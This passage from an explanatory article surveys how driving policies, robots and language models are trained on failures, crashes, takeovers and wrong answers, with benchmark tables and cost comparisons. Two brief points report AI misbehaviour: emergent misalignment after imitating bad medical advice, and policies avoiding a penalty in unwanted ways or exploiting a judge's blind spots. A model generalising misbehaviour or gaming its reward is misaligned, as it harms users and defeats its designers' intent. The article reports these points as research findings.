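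collisions × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12,

with every term between 0 and 1. A trajectory that scores 0 for collisions gets 0 overall, however much progress it makes. The policy first learns from a mixture of this score and similarity to the human path. It then goes through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that other researchers developed for language models:

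1. Sample 1,024 trajectories from the policy.
2. Choose the one that is best by the combined measure of safety and similarity to the human path. Call it w.
3. From those with a safety score below 0.3, reject the one closest to the human path. Call it l.
4. Lower the loss −log σ(β [log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l)]), where π₀ is the policy before this stage, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

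The loss falls as the policy moves probability from the rejected action l to the preferred action w. Cloning pushes an action's score down by an amount equal to the action's probability, so it hardly affects an action that is already improbable. But with β = 0.1, as in DriveDPO, a preference pair initially pushes the rejected action's score down by 0.05, whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. The method has to find the action first, though, and a policy that proposes an action once in a million tries will rarely include it among 1,024 samples.

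The researchers tested the policy on NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 test cases from real recordings. A collision score of 100 means that the car never caused a collision:

| Training signal | Collision score | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Simulator's rules | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
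| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
| Human drivers, for comparison | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The policy that learned only from the rules did worse on collisions than the one that only imitated people, even though the rules penalise collisions and the recordings never label them. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the rules-only policy driving aggressively and ignoring human intentions. The demonstrations had conveyed some caution that the rules did not.

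The choice of bad example also mattered. The overall score was 90.0 when the rejected trajectory was unsafe but close to the human one, compared with 89.3 when it was whichever trajectory scored lowest. A policy that has learned from people gains little from rejecting an obvious mistake, such as driving into a river, and more from rejecting a trajectory that looks like good driving but ends in a collision.

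These scores probably overstate the method's performance, because the same formula was used to train the policy and to score it. The researchers acknowledge that the formula cannot capture every risk. On a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, where the car's actions change what happens next, the policy completed 31% of routes, compared with 30% for an older method.

### Can a crash serve as a lesson?

A recording of a real crash rarely shows how to escape, so it is a bad demonstration even for a planner that needs to learn about crashes. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, add that collecting such recordings is dangerous and ethically problematic. They generated crashes from written descriptions instead, and 1,902 of the 53,510 simulated scenes passed their checks. One check discarded any scene in which every available trajectory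 ended in a collision, so each remaining scene had at least one that avoided it.

Their planner does not imitate anyone. A simulator scores every trajectory the planner could have taken, and the planner learns to predict the scores. This gives it the lesson that the crash recording lacks, namely which other actions would have worked. On 200 crash scenarios that the researchers kept out of training, the collision scores, with 1 as the best possible, were:

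| Planner | Crash scenarios | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.28 | not reported |
| Imitation and simulator scores | 0.48 | 0.981 |
| Simulator scores only | 0.53 | 0.982 |
| Simulator scores, with crashes in the training data | 0.625 | 0.980 |

Training on crashes helped without making ordinary driving noticeably worse, but a score of 0.625 on crash scenarios is still poor, since every crash was avoidable. The planner in the last row saw ten batches of ordinary driving for each batch of crashes. When Wang and colleagues cut this to five, the score on crash scenarios rose slightly, to about 0.65, but the score on ordinary driving fell to 0.967. The change would reduce collisions overall only if about a third of all driving consisted of imminent crashes.

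In *SafeAlign-VLA*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) look for bad examples in ordinary driving recordings. They label a recorded path as negative if the car comes within two seconds of a collision at current speeds. About 35,000 of roughly 103,000 NAVSIM training samples are negative by this rule, even though they come from competent human drivers. A program then works out a safer path along the same lane by changing the car's speed. The researchers train the model on the bad path with an explanation of what was wrong, train it to produce the safer path, and finally reward it for staying close to the good path and away from the bad one.

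On DeepAccident, a set of simulated accidents, the resulting model had a collision rate of 3.36%, compared with 5.13% for the best of five general-purpose models. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative examples, because the whole training method differed. The NAVSIM tests isolate it better, and the gains there are small. Adding negative examples to the first stage of training raised the collision score from 98.2 to 98.8 and the overall score from 87.8 to 88.3, but slightly reduced progress. The complete method reached 89.1 overall, with a collision score of 98.6.

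Good recordings of dangerous situations may work as well as bad examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, start from videos of rare events such as roadworks, which often come from a single forward-facing camera. Their system generates the missing side and rear views, so that a model designed for several cameras can learn from the footage. They then tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model for driving, on rare events in a simulator:

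| Further training for Alpamayo R1 | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary trajectories | 11.1% |
| The same, with rare events from real cameras | 0% |
| The same, with rare events and generated views | 0% |
| The same, with generated views from a second source added | 5.6% |

Most of the improvement apparently came from the ordinary trajectories. The text mentions 53 test events, but the percentages fit a total of about 18, so the fall from 11.1% to zero would be a difference of only two events. Even if those 18 events were independent, seeing no collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of 15%. The generated views did about as well as real ones, which makes dashcam footage more useful, but Liu and colleagues also found that extra footage helps only when it resembles situations the model handles badly.

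### Robots that learn from failure

Roboticists asked early on what a robot could learn from people who cannot do a task. In "Donut as I Do" (2011), Grollman and Billard treated failed demonstrations as examples of what not to do. An ordinary method would fit a bell curve to the actions people took and choose the most probable one, which here would repeat the failure. Grollman and Billard used a curve that dips in the middle, like a cross-section of a doughnut, so the robot avoids the average failed action and tries others nearby. The more people's attempts varied, the more widely it searches.

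This assumes that the failures surround a solution, as they might when some people throw a ball too hard and others too softly. It works best when there are few quantities to vary. With one quantity, the robot can try a little more or a little less, but with 20, even choosing between more and less for each gives over a million combinations. In a follow-up article, Grollman and Billard concluded that a robot would probably need more information from the user in such cases.

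A robot can also produce the failures itself. In 2017 Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta crashed a small drone into objects about 11,500 times and trained a network to distinguish images taken just before a collision from those taken while the drone was still safe. Nobody had to label the images by hand, because the drone's sensors registered each impact. Few machines are cheap and light enough for this, and nobody could collect data on injuries such as scalded hands this way.

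More recent systems combine a robot's own attempts with help from a person who takes over when something starts to go wrong. Questioning the demonstrator about the learner's own states, as DAgger does, pursues the same aim, but a takeover also prevents the failure. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used takeovers to train its π*0.6 model, which it presented in November 2025. The method works roughly as follows:

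1. Start with a policy trained on demonstrations and let the robot work, with a person ready to take over by teleoperation.
2. Have people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Train a second network to predict how long the robot still needs to finish successfully, counting failure as a very long time.
4. Label an action "good" if it brings success closer than expected, and "bad" if not. Label all human corrections "good".
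5. Train the policy on everything, with the labels as part of its input, and always give it the label "good" when it works.

The policy can then learn from a failed attempt without imitating it, because the label distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones. The company reported that the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

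These are the company's own results, and they concern competence. The second network measures time to success, so a quicker way of washing a cup counts as an improvement even if it splashes hot water towards someone, unless a person marks that attempt as a failure or intervenes. Marking an attempt as a failure also doesn't record how bad the failure was.

Safety drivers supply similar data when they take over from a self-driving car. Tian and colleagues describe SpanVLA, which learns from good driving, bad driving and recoveries, using takeovers on real roads. A takeover can show that the car was heading for trouble, but not which earlier action was the mistake. The driver may also take over out of nervousness, and the policy would then learn to avoid something harmless.

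### Wrong answers for language models

Bad examples are easy to collect from language models, which produce plenty of wrong answers to mathematics problems at no risk to anyone. Setlur and colleagues found in 2024 that training on correct solutions alone could make a model rely more on misleading patterns, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step. Including wrong solutions in a suitable way improved results about as much as using eight times as many synthetic problems and solutions.

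The suitable method was to judge each step of a solution separately. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of attempts when it continues after the second step of a wrong solution, but in only 5% when it continues after the third. The third step is then probably the mistake, and training should discourage that step but not the two before it. Locating the mistake this way takes many extra attempts from each step, but a program can check the final answers.

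In 2025 Hamdan and Yuret measured how much models learn from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then ranked each possible answer by

log p₊(answer) − log p₋(answer),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities from the two copies. Suppose the first copy gives a correct answer a probability of 0.40 and a plausible mistake 0.45. On its own, it would choose the mistake. If the second copy gives them 0.10 and 0.50, the ratios are 4 and 0.9, and the combination chooses correctly.

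During one phase of training, training on a wrong answer improved the results much more than training on a right one. Plausible mistakes helped more than absurd ones, as they did for the driving policy that learned from unsafe paths close to the human driver's. Training on right answers alone did little to lower the probability of plausible mistakes. A robot trained by behavioral cloning can treat dropping a cup and scrubbing it alike because of the same weakness.

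Later in 2025, Zhu and colleagues split reinforcement learning on mathematics into two parts, one that rewards right answers and one that penalises wrong ones. Penalties alone improved the models and often matched the complete method. Rewards alone improved the first attempt but made attempts less varied, so the model was less likely to find a solution when it had many tries. A penalty moves probability from a wrong answer to the alternatives that were already plausible under the model, so it works well if the model can already produce a better answer.

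For values, this condition is harder to meet and the checking is harder to do, because someone has to judge each reply or write criteria for judging it. Labels also have to reach the training process intact, because the same bad example teaches opposite lessons depending on whether the model learns to imitate it or to make it less likely. Work on emergent misalignment showed that a model that learns to imitate bad medical advice can start to misbehave on other subjects.

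### What each signal costs

At the earlier wage of $40 an hour, corrections are cheap at first. A person watching a robot that fails every ten minutes can correct it six times an hour, at under $7 each. Once the robot fails only every 100 hours, each correction costs $4,000. If a child reaches into the sink once in 10,000 hours, correcting how the robot responds costs $400,000, the same as waiting to record a demonstration, although the robot does some useful work in the meantime. One person could watch ten robots and bring this down to $40,000, but would be less likely to notice the child in time.

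A person watching a robot can correct mistakes that develop slowly, such as a towel being folded badly, but will react too late to a sudden one. If the person takes one second to react, a robot that issues five commands a second will carry out five of them in that time, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour will travel 14 metres.

| Signal | What somebody has to provide | Cost of another example | What can go wrong |
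|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A definition of the bad event and a way to detect it | Seconds of computing in a simulator | The policy avoids the penalty in an unwanted way, or does harm that the definition leaves out |
| Pair of good and bad behaviour | A judge, or a formula that ranks the two | From almost nothing to an expert's time | The policy learns the judge's blind spots |
| Human correction | A person who watches and can take over | $7 to $400,000 in the examples above | The person reacts too late, or intervenes without need |
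| Real failure | Something that can safely fail | The damage | Somebody gets hurt |

Penalties take the least effort to apply but the most foresight, because designers must anticipate which mistakes to penalize. Lu and colleagues could apply theirs in millions of simulated segments, but those penalties covered only collisions and road edges, and the policy's new mistakes involved lanes. They could add a penalty for bad lane changes, but a later policy might then make some other kind of mistake. A small reward for progress got the car moving again without much loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe, so each new penalty or reward has to be tested with the others.

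A person supervising a robot can step in without having defined the danger beforehand. Someone watching a robot pour from a kettle would stop it when a child reached into the sink, even if no designer had ever thought of children. That single takeover could alert the designers to the danger, and they could then generate thousands of simulated cases with a penalty attached. Expensive human supervision would have to catch each danger only once. This works for near misses and for harm that people can undo, but if the watcher reacts a second too late, the designers learn about the danger from an injury.
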